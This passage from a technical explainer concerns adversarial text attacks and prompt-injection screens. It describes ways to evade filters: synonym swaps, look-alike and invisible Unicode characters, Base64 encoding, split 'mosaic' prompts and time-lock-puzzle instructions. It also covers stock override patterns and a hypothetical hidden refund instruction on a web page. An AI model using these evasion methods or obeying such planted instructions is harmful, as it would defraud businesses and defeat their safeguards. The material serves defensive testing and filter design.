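Morris and colleagues think the wording of the question explains much of the difference from earlier results. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. For example, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a negative review, and BERT then labelled the review positive. Only one word changed, but a reader might well call the altered review positive too. Their explanation is plausible, but Morris and colleagues do not report putting both questions to the same people, and their paid workers may have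 differed from Jin and colleagues' volunteers in other ways. The workers also disagreed with one another, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer for a text.

### Tuning the attack to human judgement

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter similarity thresholds for TextFooler. They first asked workers whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 based on the answers. They then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, using a different sentence encoder from TextFooler's. Workers rated 100 texts at each threshold and, on average, agreed that the texts generated at 0.98 kept their meaning. Finally, Morris and colleagues added a grammar checker to reject swaps that introduced errors. They called the new attack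 TFAdjusted and ran it against BERT.

| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The ratings rose to about 4, and the attack lost most of its success. Morris and colleagues removed the constraints one at a time to find out which was responsible. The word threshold, which requires closer synonyms, made the most difference. On short film reviews, removing it raised the success rate from 10.6 to 52.9 per cent, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7 per cent and removing the grammar checker raised it to only 11.6 per cent.

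The drop does not mean that nearly all of TextFooler's successes were invalid, because a similarity score tracks meaning only roughly and a strict threshold rejects some good swaps along with the bad ones. TFAdjusted also tries only single-word replacements, and Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would handle full paraphrases that keep the meaning. Some of the remaining failures are clear errors by BERT. For example, one review advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and BERT changed its label from negative to positive when "film" became "films".

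### A larger study of nine attacks

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 people, about half through a crowdsourcing platform and the rest through social media and university networks. The study used nine attacks from the TextAttack library, at their default settings, against models that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative.

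Each participant first read five altered and five original texts, one at a time. For each one, they chose a label, rated how clear the meaning was, and guessed whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. Later they saw four altered texts next to their originals and rated how well each one kept the original meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

Participants gave the dataset's label to 71.86 per cent of the altered texts and 88.78 per cent of the originals, so the attacks account for a gap of only about 17 points. Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise the 28.14 per cent of altered texts that people labelled differently from the dataset, but people also disagreed with the dataset on 11.22 per cent of the originals. The results varied widely between attacks.

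| Attack | Correct label | Meaning kept (1–4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| Original texts | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

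CLARE, BAE and BERT-Attack all take their replacements from a language model. With BAE and CLARE, people did little better than chance, probably because many of the replacements were not synonyms. IGA, FGA and PSO use evolutionary searches, like the genetic attack, and Kuleshov's attack is greedy, like TextFooler.

Participants labelled TextFooler's texts correctly 85.9 per cent of the time, which was not significantly less often than for the originals. But each attack received only about 210 labels, so the statistical test could have missed a real gap of around five percentage points. The same participants gave TextFooler's texts only 2.47 out of 4 for keeping the original meaning. These results are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably negative.

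Participants judged 60.3 per cent of all the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4 per cent of the originals. Morris and colleagues had found similar rates on short film reviews, where workers correctly identified 570 of 1,000 altered texts and wrongly flagged 186 of 1,000 originals. The workers' overall accuracy fell from 69.2 per cent on these texts to 58.8 per cent on TFAdjusted's, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

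Dyrmishi and colleagues probably overstate how suspicious typical altered texts look. They spread their sample as evenly as they could over different amounts of alteration, up to 40 per cent of the words, whereas TextFooler changed an average of 6 to 17 per cent of the words in the reviews used by Jin and colleagues. People were more suspicious of texts with more changes and found them less clear. The amount of change had no detectable effect on whether people chose the correct label, so the label results are less likely to be biased in this way. FGA and IGA never changed more than 20 per cent of the words, which makes them look better in the last column than they otherwise would.

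The study's conclusion about grammar is also doubtful. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants judged 44.6 per cent of texts with grammar errors to be computer-altered, compared with 73.0 per cent of texts without them, and conclude that errors do not arouse suspicion. But the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the 44.6 per cent figure is for texts that got a "yes", the two figures are swapped, and bad grammar did make people suspicious. That would also explain why participants seemed to report fewer errors as more words were changed, while a grammar checker found more.

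### Why the ratings disagree

The results depend on the task as well as the question. In *AdvExpander*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers label 200 of TextFooler's texts for each of two tasks, taking the majority vote of three workers per text. On long film reviews, the share of correct labels fell only from 88.0 per cent for the originals to 84.0 for the altered versions. On pairs of questions, where the workers judged whether both asked the same thing, it fell from 85.0 to 71.5 per cent. A review usually expresses its verdict in several places, so the verdict can still be clear after a bad synonym. Whether two questions match may depend on a single phrase such as "mechanical engineer", in which TextFooler replaced "mechanical" with "mechanised". Shao and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, so they had an interest in finding faults in TextFooler, but their result for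 film reviews is close to Dyrmishi and colleagues'.

Raters also judge an attack more favourably when it doesn't have to lower a model's accuracy as far. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked crowd workers separate questions about paraphrase, naturalness and sentiment, and TextFooler generally did best of the three attacks they rated. But its task was easier than in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Xu and colleagues let it change at most seven words, and at the stronger of the two settings they rated, it lowered an older network's accuracy on short business reviews from 96.8 to 73.6 per cent. In the original experiments, it had lowered BERT's accuracy on business reviews to 6.6 per cent. Even at the milder setting, Xu and colleagues found that some of the successes of all three attacks came from changing the sentiment that readers saw.

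The right criterion depends on the classifier's task. A sentiment classifier only has to get the sentiment right, so if it labels an altered review positive when readers still find it negative, it has made a mistake, however clumsy the wording. By this standard, most of TextFooler's successes are genuine. It flipped 86.6 per cent of BERT's correct labels on short film reviews. If 8 per cent of those altered texts had really changed sentiment, as Jin and colleagues' judges found for the older network, the rate would still be about 80 per cent. Under TFAdjusted's much stricter standard for meaning, the rate is 10.6 per cent, so a robustness score reported without its criterion could be off by about 70 percentage points.

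All these ratings date from 2019 to 2023 and concern attacks on BERT and smaller models. A developer testing a guard classifier in 2026 would need new ratings of the texts that fooled it.

### When a language model reads the text

The text that filters try to stop is often meant for a human reader. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the examples of fake news and hate speech, which have to get past the filter and then affect a person. An altered text fails if readers no longer find the insult insulting or if the phishing email is too awkward to believe. By contrast, the hidden line on the kettle page only has to make the shop's assistant issue a refund, and the attacker would prefer that no person read it.

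*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that the limits on an altered input should come from what a real attacker needs. The paper, which is mainly about images, distinguishes five levels of freedom:

- The attacker has to start from a given input and make changes that nobody can detect.
- The attacker has to keep the content of a given input but can change it visibly. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers want to see the fight and will put up with it.
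- The attacker can use any input that looks or sounds innocent, such as an advertisement that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant while its owner is listening.
- The attacker can use any input that carries a certain payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
- The attacker can use any input at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone that recognises faces.

The paper looks for a real system where an attacker would need undetectable changes and finds no compelling example. Jailbreaks and prompt injections mostly belong with spam and malware, since they deliver a payload. The attacker can write them from scratch, so it doesn't matter how many words differ from some original. They can also be ungrammatical or plainly suspicious as long as they work.

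An altered input can therefore be valid for readers, meaning that people still see the property that made the original a fair test, such as an insult or a complaint, or valid for the downstream model, meaning that it still makes that model do what the original made it do. It can be valid in one sense but not the other. Suppose a tester alters a hidden instruction to approve all refunds, and the guard classifier lets the new version through. If "approve" has become "applaud", the assistant has no refund to issue, so the classifier was right to let the text through. If the swap has produced a clumsy sentence that the assistant still obeys, raters would mark it down as unnatural, but the shop would lose money. A smooth paraphrase could get top marks from raters and still have no effect, because the assistant responds only to certain phrasings.

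The rating studies give some idea of how synonym swaps might affect prompts. Dropping the grammar checker raised TFAdjusted's success on short film reviews by only one point, so attackers who swap synonyms may gain little from ignoring grammar. Preserving meaning was the harder constraint, and a similar one applies to injections, because the instruction must still work. In this respect an instruction is probably more like a question pair than a film review. Changing the verb or the account number can stop it from working, and a search that targets the words a filter relies on may well pick those words. If so, the film review results overstate how effective altered prompts would be.

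On the other hand, a synonym test leaves out changes such as adding irrelevant text or disguising words in ways the model can undo, so it could make a filter look safer than it is. None of the five rating studies tested whether altered texts still worked on a language model that acts on them, so the size of either effect for prompts can only be inferred from these studies.

A developer can directly measure whether altered prompts still work on the downstream model. With the filter turned off, the developer connects the assistant to a dummy refund tool and sends it both the original and the altered prompts, several times each because the model's replies vary. Suppose there are 100 injections, and the originals produce a refund request in 40 per cent of runs. The filter misses 10 of the originals, so about 4 should produce a request. After the words are swapped, the filter misses 70, but the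 altered versions work in only 10 per cent of runs, so about 7 should produce a request. Both estimates assume that the injections the filter misses are as likely to work as the others. Swapping the words therefore increases the number of misses sevenfold but less than doubles the expected number of refund requests.

Naturalness still matters where a person checks the text before the model acts. The shop might have staff read the messages behind large refund requests. Judging by the ratings, staff would notice many altered messages but also suspect many harmless ones. If they read every message and wrongly suspected 21.4 per cent of the harmless ones, as Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants did with original texts, they would flag about 2,100 of the 9,980 harmless messages the shop receives in a week. The real number would probably be lower, because the participants knew they were looking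 for altered texts and half of the texts they saw had been altered.

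## Rules and code open to inspection: how pattern-based screens are built and where they fail

The rules in a pattern-based screen are short enough to read, so a developer can work out many of its mistakes before customers use it. With a trained classifier, nobody can tell from the parameters which messages it will get wrong, so testers probe it with altered inputs.

### Building a screen

A developer writing the kitchen appliance shop's screen from scratch first decides which text to scan. Besides the customer's latest message, the prompt may include earlier turns, fetched documents and tool results. OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to various companies' models, scans the text of every message by default, whoever wrote it. Developers can narrow the scan to what users typed, which avoids false alarms from documents but lets through any instructions planted in them.

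The developer may also cap the length of the input. A script that Open Identity Platform (2026) published for its gateway joins the contents of all the messages in a request and checks their total length against a maximum. A cap limits the computation needed for scanning and stops very long attacks. But because this one applies to the whole conversation, a customer with a complicated problem could reach it even if each of her messages is short.

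The next step is normalisation, which converts different ways of writing the same text into one form. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many characters that look alike or are invisible. A simple rule can miss a word if a Cyrillic "о" replaces the Latin "o", or if the word contains a soft hyphen, which is usually invisible. OpenRouter therefore scans a cleaned copy of each message alongside the original. Deleting an invisible character might run two words together, so it also scans a second copy in which those characters become spaces. Each copy takes time to scan, and cleaning can erase real differences. For example, OpenRouter removes accents, so it treats a line that starts with "Systém:" as an attempt to imitate the application's own instructions, just as it does with "System:". A customer who lists her computer's details under "System:" would presumably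 be flagged too.

Some attackers encode their instructions, for example in Base64, which represents any data with 64 ordinary characters. If the shop's language model can decode these instructions, the screen needs to decode them too. OpenRouter decodes Base64 and hexadecimal, then looks for suspicious keywords in the result. This adds work for every string that looks encoded, and the screen could flag a harmless log file that a customer pastes in encoded form if it contains one of the keywords. If the assistant only needs plain sentences and order numbers, the shop might do better to reject long encoded strings.

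The screen can now match the text against its word lists and regular expressions. This step takes the least computation, but someone has to keep the rules up to date.

To catch misspellings, the developer can allow a small edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one word into another. With one edit allowed, "cancl" matches "cancel", but "order" also matches "older" and "border". Short words are the most likely to match other words by accident. Open Identity Platform's script looks only for keywords with scrambled middle letters and skips words of fewer than four letters. OpenRouter allows one edit or a scramble per keyword, but only inside a suspicious phrase that would match one of its exact rules once corrected. "Systemd", a Linux component whose name is one letter away from "system", therefore passes this check on its own.

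A screen can also add up several weak signs into a score. Sample code in OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives one point for each of six words, including "password", "admin" and "system", and two points for each of three phrases. A message that scores three or more goes to a person for review. A customer who writes "Our administrator lost the password for both coffee systems" scores three, because the code also finds "admin" inside "administrator" and "system" inside "systems". Raising the threshold would let her message through without review, but also attacks that score three.

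Finally, the developer chooses what happens after a match. OpenRouter can flag the request, which records the match and forwards the text unchanged, redact the matching words, or block the whole request. Flagging stops no attacks, but it lets the developer count false alarms on their own traffic before blocking any requests. Redaction can remove more than the matching words. If a rule matches only the cleaned copy, OpenRouter can't determine which characters to remove from the original, so it replaces the whole segment. If the match is in the structured arguments of a tool call, it replaces every text value, including those that did not match.

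OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its guide to AI security, describes intermediate responses, such as reduced functionality or temporary human oversight. It also states that logging may be enough when the detection is doubtful or the possible harm negligible. The shop could switch off the refund tool after a doubtful match and let the assistant keep answering questions. An honest customer would wait longer for her refund but still get help.

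### One rule and four messages

A harmless example is enough to show how a rule goes wrong. Suppose the shop wants every request to cancel an order to go to a member of staff, and the developer writes this rule, which ignores capital letters:

`cancel\s+(my\s+)?order`

The pattern matches "cancel", then a space, then optionally "my" and another space, then "order". The table shows how it handles four messages. The last customer copied the word "cancel" from a web page, along with an invisible soft hyphen.

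| Message | Asks to cancel? | Match on original text | Match after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When will my kettle arrive?" | No | No | No |
| "I can't find the 'cancel order' button you mentioned." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I've changed my mind, so please don't send the toaster." | Yes | No | No |
| "Please cancel my order." (hidden soft hyphen) | Yes | No | Yes |

On the original text, the rule misses both cancellations and flags a customer who is only quoting the shop's wording. Normalising the text first lets the rule catch one of the cancellations, but it still can't catch the toaster message, which contains neither "cancel" nor "order".

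The developer could add "don't send" to the rule, but then it would also match "please don't send the invoice by post". Exempting text in quotation marks would remove the false alarm about the button. But in a screen against prompt injection, the exemption would let attackers through, because they can put their instructions in quotation marks and the language model may still follow them.

### Reading three rule sets

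OWASP's cheat sheet is a teaching example, but developers can copy its code, and OpenRouter names it as a source for its own patterns. In a July 2026 copy, the filter has four regular expressions, which match a command to ignore earlier instructions, a claim that the assistant is now in developer mode, the words "system override" and a demand to reveal the prompt. The filter also checks each word in a message against six keywords, including "delete", "ignore" and "system", to catch scrambled spellings.

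This second check has a mistake that is easy to see in the code. It flags any word that has the same length as the target word, the same first and last letters, and the same letters in between in any order, which includes the correctly spelled word. A customer who asks "How do I delete my account?" therefore gets the reply "I cannot process that request." The check also misses any misspelling that adds or drops a letter, although the cheat sheet gives a version of "delete" with a missing letter as an example of this kind of attack.

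The filter checks the original text for attacks and cleans it only afterwards, so cleaning cannot affect whether the filter blocks it. The cleaned text then goes to the language model. One cleaning rule reduces any run of four or more identical characters to a single character, so a question about a £10000 invoice reaches the model as a question about a £10 invoice.

OWASP supplies 14 test strings with the code. By the rules as written, the filter matches eight and misses six, including a Base64 string and a phrase with spaces between its letters. Two of the eight match only because of the mistake with correctly spelled words. Fixing the mistake will stop the filter from blocking customers who want to delete their accounts, but it will also lower the number of matches from eight to six, so someone who looked only at the test score might conclude that the fix had made the filter worse.

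OpenRouter's documentation, which has no version number or date, described a much more careful screen in late 2026. The screen covers Base64, spaced-out letters and misspellings with an extra or missing letter. It cleans copies of the text for matching and leaves the forwarded text alone, so an invoice for £10000 stays as it is. It also allows for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which Unicode builds from invisible "tag" characters that attackers can use to hide text. These features make the rules harder to follow, because to predict what will happen to a message, a developer has to know which copy matched, whether the phrase ran across two parts of the message and which action applies. Blocking and flagging join the text parts of a message before matching, but redaction scans each part separately, so OpenRouter can block a phrase split across two parts but can't redact it.

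The open-source toolkit prompt-shield started from similar rules, with a severity label for each and a method for combining them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026; version 4.0, 28 July 2026) describes later additions, up to the toolkit's 0.7 releases. One borrows a method biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It lines up the words of a message with those of a known attack, allowing gaps and giving partial credit for words with related meanings. Another looks for a sudden change of writing style inside a document, which may show where someone inserted an instruction. It does not work on short texts, so it suits the manufacturer's kettle page better than a customer's message.

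### Why screens miss attacks

Rewording is the most obvious cause of failure. A rule matches particular words, but a language model can follow the same instruction in many other words. Adding phrases to the rule catches only the wordings the developer has thought of. Munirathinam's alignment method goes further because it tolerates synonyms and filler words. However, when Munirathinam tested it against an attacker who knew its table of related words, the number of attacks it detected fell from 19 out of 20 to none. Guard classifiers are another option, and according to Munirathinam they handle paraphrases better but often flag legitimate questions about prompt injection.

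Other languages cause a similar problem. English rules can't match an instruction in Polish, which the shop's assistant may understand well. Normalising doesn't help because it changes only the form of the letters. The developer can translate the rules, but each language then needs its own phrases, misspellings and checks for false alarms. Translating each message into English before matching avoids this, but it requires another model call and can introduce translation errors. The *LLM Application Security Canvas*, a checklist from the security consultancy WithSecure, suggests checking that the input is in an expected language and character set. That suits a shop that serves customers only in English, though it would still turn away some people the assistant could have helped, and a short message with a foreign product name may be hard to classify.

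Some attacks succeed because the filter and the language model process the same characters differently. A model may decode scrambled words or text hidden in invisible characters that the filter's rules miss. OpenRouter reduces this mismatch by checking cleaned copies of the text, but its table of look-alike letters covers only those visually identical to Latin ones. It also forwards the original text, so any disguise that the cleaning does not undo still reaches the model.

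A stricter repair is to send the model the same cleaned text that the filter scanned, which removes invisible characters for both. But cleaning can damage names, prices or text in other scripts, as OWASP's sample code does with £10000. The shop could limit the damage by cleaning only free text and passing prices and order numbers separately. This repair doesn't help with misspellings or codes that the model can still interpret after cleaning.

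A screen also fails if it never receives the text. OpenRouter does not scan files, images or audio. It scans the arguments of a tool call if they arrive as a string but not if they arrive as a structured object. It also forwards several fields unscanned, including some that carry web search results, documents, tool results or the model's earlier reasoning. OpenRouter warns that its list of exceptions is incomplete. If the shop's assistant receives the manufacturer's kettle page as a search result in one of these fields, the hidden instruction to approve all refunds reaches the model unscanned.

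The developer can fix this by scanning the page when the application fetches it, before it becomes part of the request. For images, the application must first extract any text, and it might miss some that the model can read. Scanning more documents also produces more false alarms. For example, a manufacturer's correction slip that tells readers to disregard part of the kettle manual may look like an injection. Someone also has to recheck the list of fields whenever the shop adds a tool or a model provider changes its message format.

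Finally, an attacker can split a forbidden request into several messages that are each harmless when read alone. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this a mosaic prompt. The user asks for the parts in separate conversations and puts them together afterwards. A rule that checks one message at a time can't detect this, but the attacker has to know how the parts fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not always know.

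Scanning the whole conversation helps if all the parts are in one place. The prompt-shield toolkit also keeps a running average of each source's scans, weighted towards the most recent. In one of Munirathinam's tests, ten suspicious messages that each fell below the alarm threshold made the toolkit block a later message that it would otherwise have allowed. OWASP recommends limiting how often each user can query a model, which slows down attackers who need many attempts. These measures depend on recognising the same person, so an attacker with several accounts can start afresh with each one. An honest customer who keeps rephrasing a question the assistant doesn't understand may also come to look suspicious. A simpler safeguard for refunds is for the shop to limit the total it pays out on each order, however the requests are worded.

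### What theory rules out

Some researchers have asked whether better engineering could ever remove these failures. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish syntactic filtering, which is based on a text's form, from semantic filtering, which is based on what the text means or does. Pattern-based screens are syntactic, while guard classifiers are meant to be semantic.

Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, published in 1953. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A message to a language model can contain a program, so no filter could correctly judge every possible message by the behaviour of the program it contains. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem strictly applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, not to real computers and messages of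 limited length. The theorem also allows a filter to judge many programs correctly and reject the rest. The shop could refuse all programs, since customers don't need to send one to return a kettle.

Their second argument concerns the model's outputs and does work for texts of limited length. It assumes that:

- the model can apply any reversible code that the user describes, such as replacing each sentence with another;
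- the user can decode the result;
- the filter sees only the output and does not know the code;
- a forbidden text remains forbidden when written in code.

Suppose the filter permits "Your order is on its way" and forbids some other text. The user and the model might have agreed that the permitted sentence stands for the forbidden text. The filter can't rule this out, so it has to forbid that sentence too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted sentence, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

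The proof is valid, but its standard is extreme, because it forbids any sentence that someone could conceivably have given a secret meaning. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result no longer applies if the filter can also see the user's input, which might contain the encoding instructions. The result also matters less when the danger is an action. For example, a refund tool that accepts only an order number and an amount cannot decode a coded refund request, so the request has no effect.

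In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a result about inputs. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the language model and has no access to the model's internal workings, that harmless prompts vary a great deal, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once.

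The puzzle in their proof asks for the value of

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times in a row, keeping the remainder each time. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is usually far smaller.

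For example, take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Then n = 77 and the exponent is 2^10 = 1,024. The solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The maker divides 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4 and calculates 2^4 = 16 with two squarings. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can find them from n, and a t so large that the filter can't finish in time.

In Ball and colleagues' construction, the sender locks a harmful instruction behind a puzzle and encodes both in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The language model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter does not, and no filter that fast can distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

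This works only with a language model built to look for such puzzles and obey what they hide. Ball and colleagues call the model's behaviour contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a fair warning, but it is no evidence that the shop's assistant has such a weakness. The theorem shows that no fast filter can be safe for every possible model, but not that every filter fails for a given model, or how often.

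Two further theorems in the paper apply even to filters with more computing time than the model, but they assume that the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a matching secret key. Rewriting prompts instead of rejecting them doesn't avoid the problem either. Ball and colleagues show that if a hidden watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a harmful instruction can too, though this result also uses a specially built model.

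### What remains possible

A developer can avoid these results by building an application that doesn't meet all of the proofs' assumptions, for example by limiting what people can ask. Glukhov and colleagues propose a fixed list of prompt templates with blanks for details such as names and dates. The shop might offer "Refund order [number] because the item was [reason]", with the reason chosen from a menu. The developer can check every template in advance, and the application can keep the contents of the blanks away from the model. However, a customer with an unusual problem may find no template that fits.

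Another way is to limit what untrusted text can cause. In Glukhov and colleagues' access-control scheme, each user, model and tool has a level of trust, and a tool acts only on instructions from sources at its own level or higher. If the kettle page has the lowest level, nothing in it can start a refund. The shop must still assign the levels correctly and prevent a model that has read the page from passing on the page's instructions at a higher level.

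Red Hat describes a related design with two kinds of model. A model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text and may return only certain types of data, such as a number or a choice from a list. A second model, which can use the tools, receives that data but never the original text. For the kettle, the first model might return "cracked" and an order number. A hidden instruction could still make that model return the wrong order number, so the refund tool needs its own checks. According to Red Hat, this design greatly reduces prompt injection in benchmarks, but developers must build it separately for each application, and the second model sometimes does worse because it lacks context.

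### Why keep a pattern-based screen

Despite these limits, a pattern-based screen is cheap to run. OpenRouter's is free and runs its rules before forwarding the request, which adds very little delay. However, a screen does not much reduce the cost of running a guard classifier behind it. In the shop's week of 10,000 messages, only 20 were attacks, so even a perfect screen would leave the classifier 9,980 messages to check. A screen placed first is useful for catching attacks that the classifier would miss, and as a fallback when the classifier is unavailable.

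The rules are also easy to explain and correct. If the screen blocks a customer, the developer can find the phrase responsible, exempt it and rerun old messages to see what else changes. A guard classifier's score of 0.83 doesn't identify the phrase responsible. Attackers can read published rules too, and Munirathinam assumes that they have the source code and the thresholds. A shop can add private rules or track suspicious sources, neither of which an attacker can look up. This slows evasion, but attackers can still learn by seeing which messages the screen blocks.

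Pattern-based screens work best on known wording. A developer can add a new attack string the day it starts circulating, without training anything, and a long, exact string will rarely appear in an honest message. In tests by prompt-shield's developer, its rules caught about 92 per cent of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45 per cent of subtler instructions planted in other text. Red Hat compares such filters to web application firewalls, which catch known attacks on websites but don't replace fixing the website. This suggests that the shop should block only long, exact matches and flag matches on single words or misspellings, and that the refund tool should check every payment regardless of the screen's result.

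## Fixed test sets: how often filters catch attacks and block harmless messages

Reading a filter's rules shows which messages it gets wrong, but not how many. Testers measure how often a filter errs by running it on a fixed test set, a list of inputs that they choose beforehand and do not change in response to the filter. The detection rate is the share of attacks in the set that the filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks. Some studies report only the detection rate, which any filter can raise to 100 per cent by blocking everything.

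### Choosing the texts and the threshold

Testers usually take attacks from public collections and may add variations written by a language model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses three public collections, but 801 of the 2,070 attacks in its main test set are variations written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. This is an easy way to get more examples of a rare attack, but Shire and Kim acknowledge that the variations may be more alike than real attacks are.

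The harmless texts need as much care as the attacks. "When will my kettle arrive?" should pass any filter, but "Please ignore my previous message, the kettle has turned up" might not. A set of delivery questions would therefore give a lower false positive rate than one full of corrections and cancellations. Shire and Kim keep 1,472 difficult harmless prompts separate from the ordinary ones. These prompts discuss security or how AI systems work without trying to manipulate the model. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found three that were not clearly harmless. A second person, who had not seen those labels, gave the same label to 199 of the 200.

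If the filter returns a score, the tester also has to choose a threshold, and should do so on texts outside the test set. Shire and Kim chose the threshold with the best F1 on separate validation texts. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged messages that really are attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Training one classifier five times, changing only the random seed, produced thresholds of 0.01, 0.11, 0.15, 0.44 and 0.90. F1 on the main test set hardly changed between runs. A developer who retrains a classifier therefore can't assume that the old threshold still suits it, even if F1 stays the same.

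Comparing filters at their default thresholds can also mislead. It is fairer to set each filter's threshold so that they all have the same false positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does this for the injection detector in LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, using harmless prompts that contain attack-like language. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the detector caught 0.29 per cent of attacks. Flagging prompts at random would have caught about 5 per cent, so on this set the detector gave its highest scores mostly to harmless prompts.

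### Overlap with the training data

A classifier may do well on a test set because it trained on the same texts or close variations of them. Shire and Kim guard against this by putting all paraphrases of a text in either the training set or the test set, never both.

Even when the texts differ, a classifier may be able to tell attacks from harmless texts by recognising their sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gathered 105,000 texts from 18 public collections, several of which contain only attacks or only harmless texts. A classifier trained on such data can learn that anything resembling an office email is harmless, without learning what an attack is. Fomin trained a separate program to guess which collection a text came from, and it was right 96.6 per cent of the time.

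Fomin then measured how much this inflates test scores. In the usual test, a classifier trains on part of each collection and is tested on the rest. In Fomin's stricter test, it trains on all the collections but one and is tested on the one left out. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one. Accuracy fell from 94.5 to 69.1 per cent on one collection, but only from 97.9 to 96.7 per cent on another.

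Fomin works for the security company Zenity, and the classifier in these tests is his own. It reads a language model's internal activity instead of the text. But classifiers that read only the text can learn the same shortcuts, and messages from a developer's customers always come from a source outside the classifier's training data.

### The same rules on six test sets

Munirathinam ran the prompt-shield toolkit's rules on six test sets, first alone and then with the detector that lines up a message's words with those of known attacks. The table gives the counts. Munirathinam built the toolkit himself, though he also publishes the unfavorable results.

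| Test set | Attacks caught, rules | Attacks caught, with alignment | False alarms, rules | False alarms, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | – | – |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| AgentHarm | 44 of 176 | 44 of 176 | 56 of 176 | 56 of 176 |
| Synthetic documents | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
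| NotInject | – | – | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |

The same rules caught 1.7 per cent of the attacks in the deepset set and 97.8 per cent of those in LLMail-Inject. Most of the LLMail-Inject attacks openly tell the model to override its instructions, in words that the rules list. The deepset attacks are mostly rewordings, which the rules miss. Either figure alone would mislead a developer who didn't know how the attacks were worded.

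LLMail-Inject has no harmless texts, so the paper's false positive rate of zero on that set doesn't measure how often the rules block harmless messages. AgentHarm does include harmless requests, but it tests whether a request is harmful, not whether it is an injection. On AgentHarm, the rules flagged 32 per cent of the harmless requests and 25 per cent of the harmful ones.

On deepset, the alignment detector caught 13 more attacks and raised no false alarms. But deepset has only 56 harmless texts, so the true false positive rate could still be about 5 per cent. On NotInject, a larger set of harmless texts containing attack-like words, false alarms rose from 3 to 13, partly because the detector treats "show" and "reveal" as related words. A request to be shown the instructions for a chemistry demonstration can therefore look like an attempt to extract the application's own instructions.

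Munirathinam built the synthetic documents knowing what the new detectors look for. On those documents, adding either the alignment detector or the toolkit's writing-style detector to the rules gave a perfect score. He later made 50 business documents in which the planted instructions had the same tone as the text around them. The style detector alone caught none of the 30 attacks and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. The rules and both detectors together caught 22 attacks and also flagged 2 harmless documents. The new documents also came from templates, so these results may not show how the toolkit would handle documents that people wrote.

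### Harmless texts with attack-like words

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject to test whether guard classifiers were reacting to single words. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in a collection of harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed the words that had little to do with attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, a third with one of these words, a third with two and a third with three. Li and Liu checked the texts by hand.

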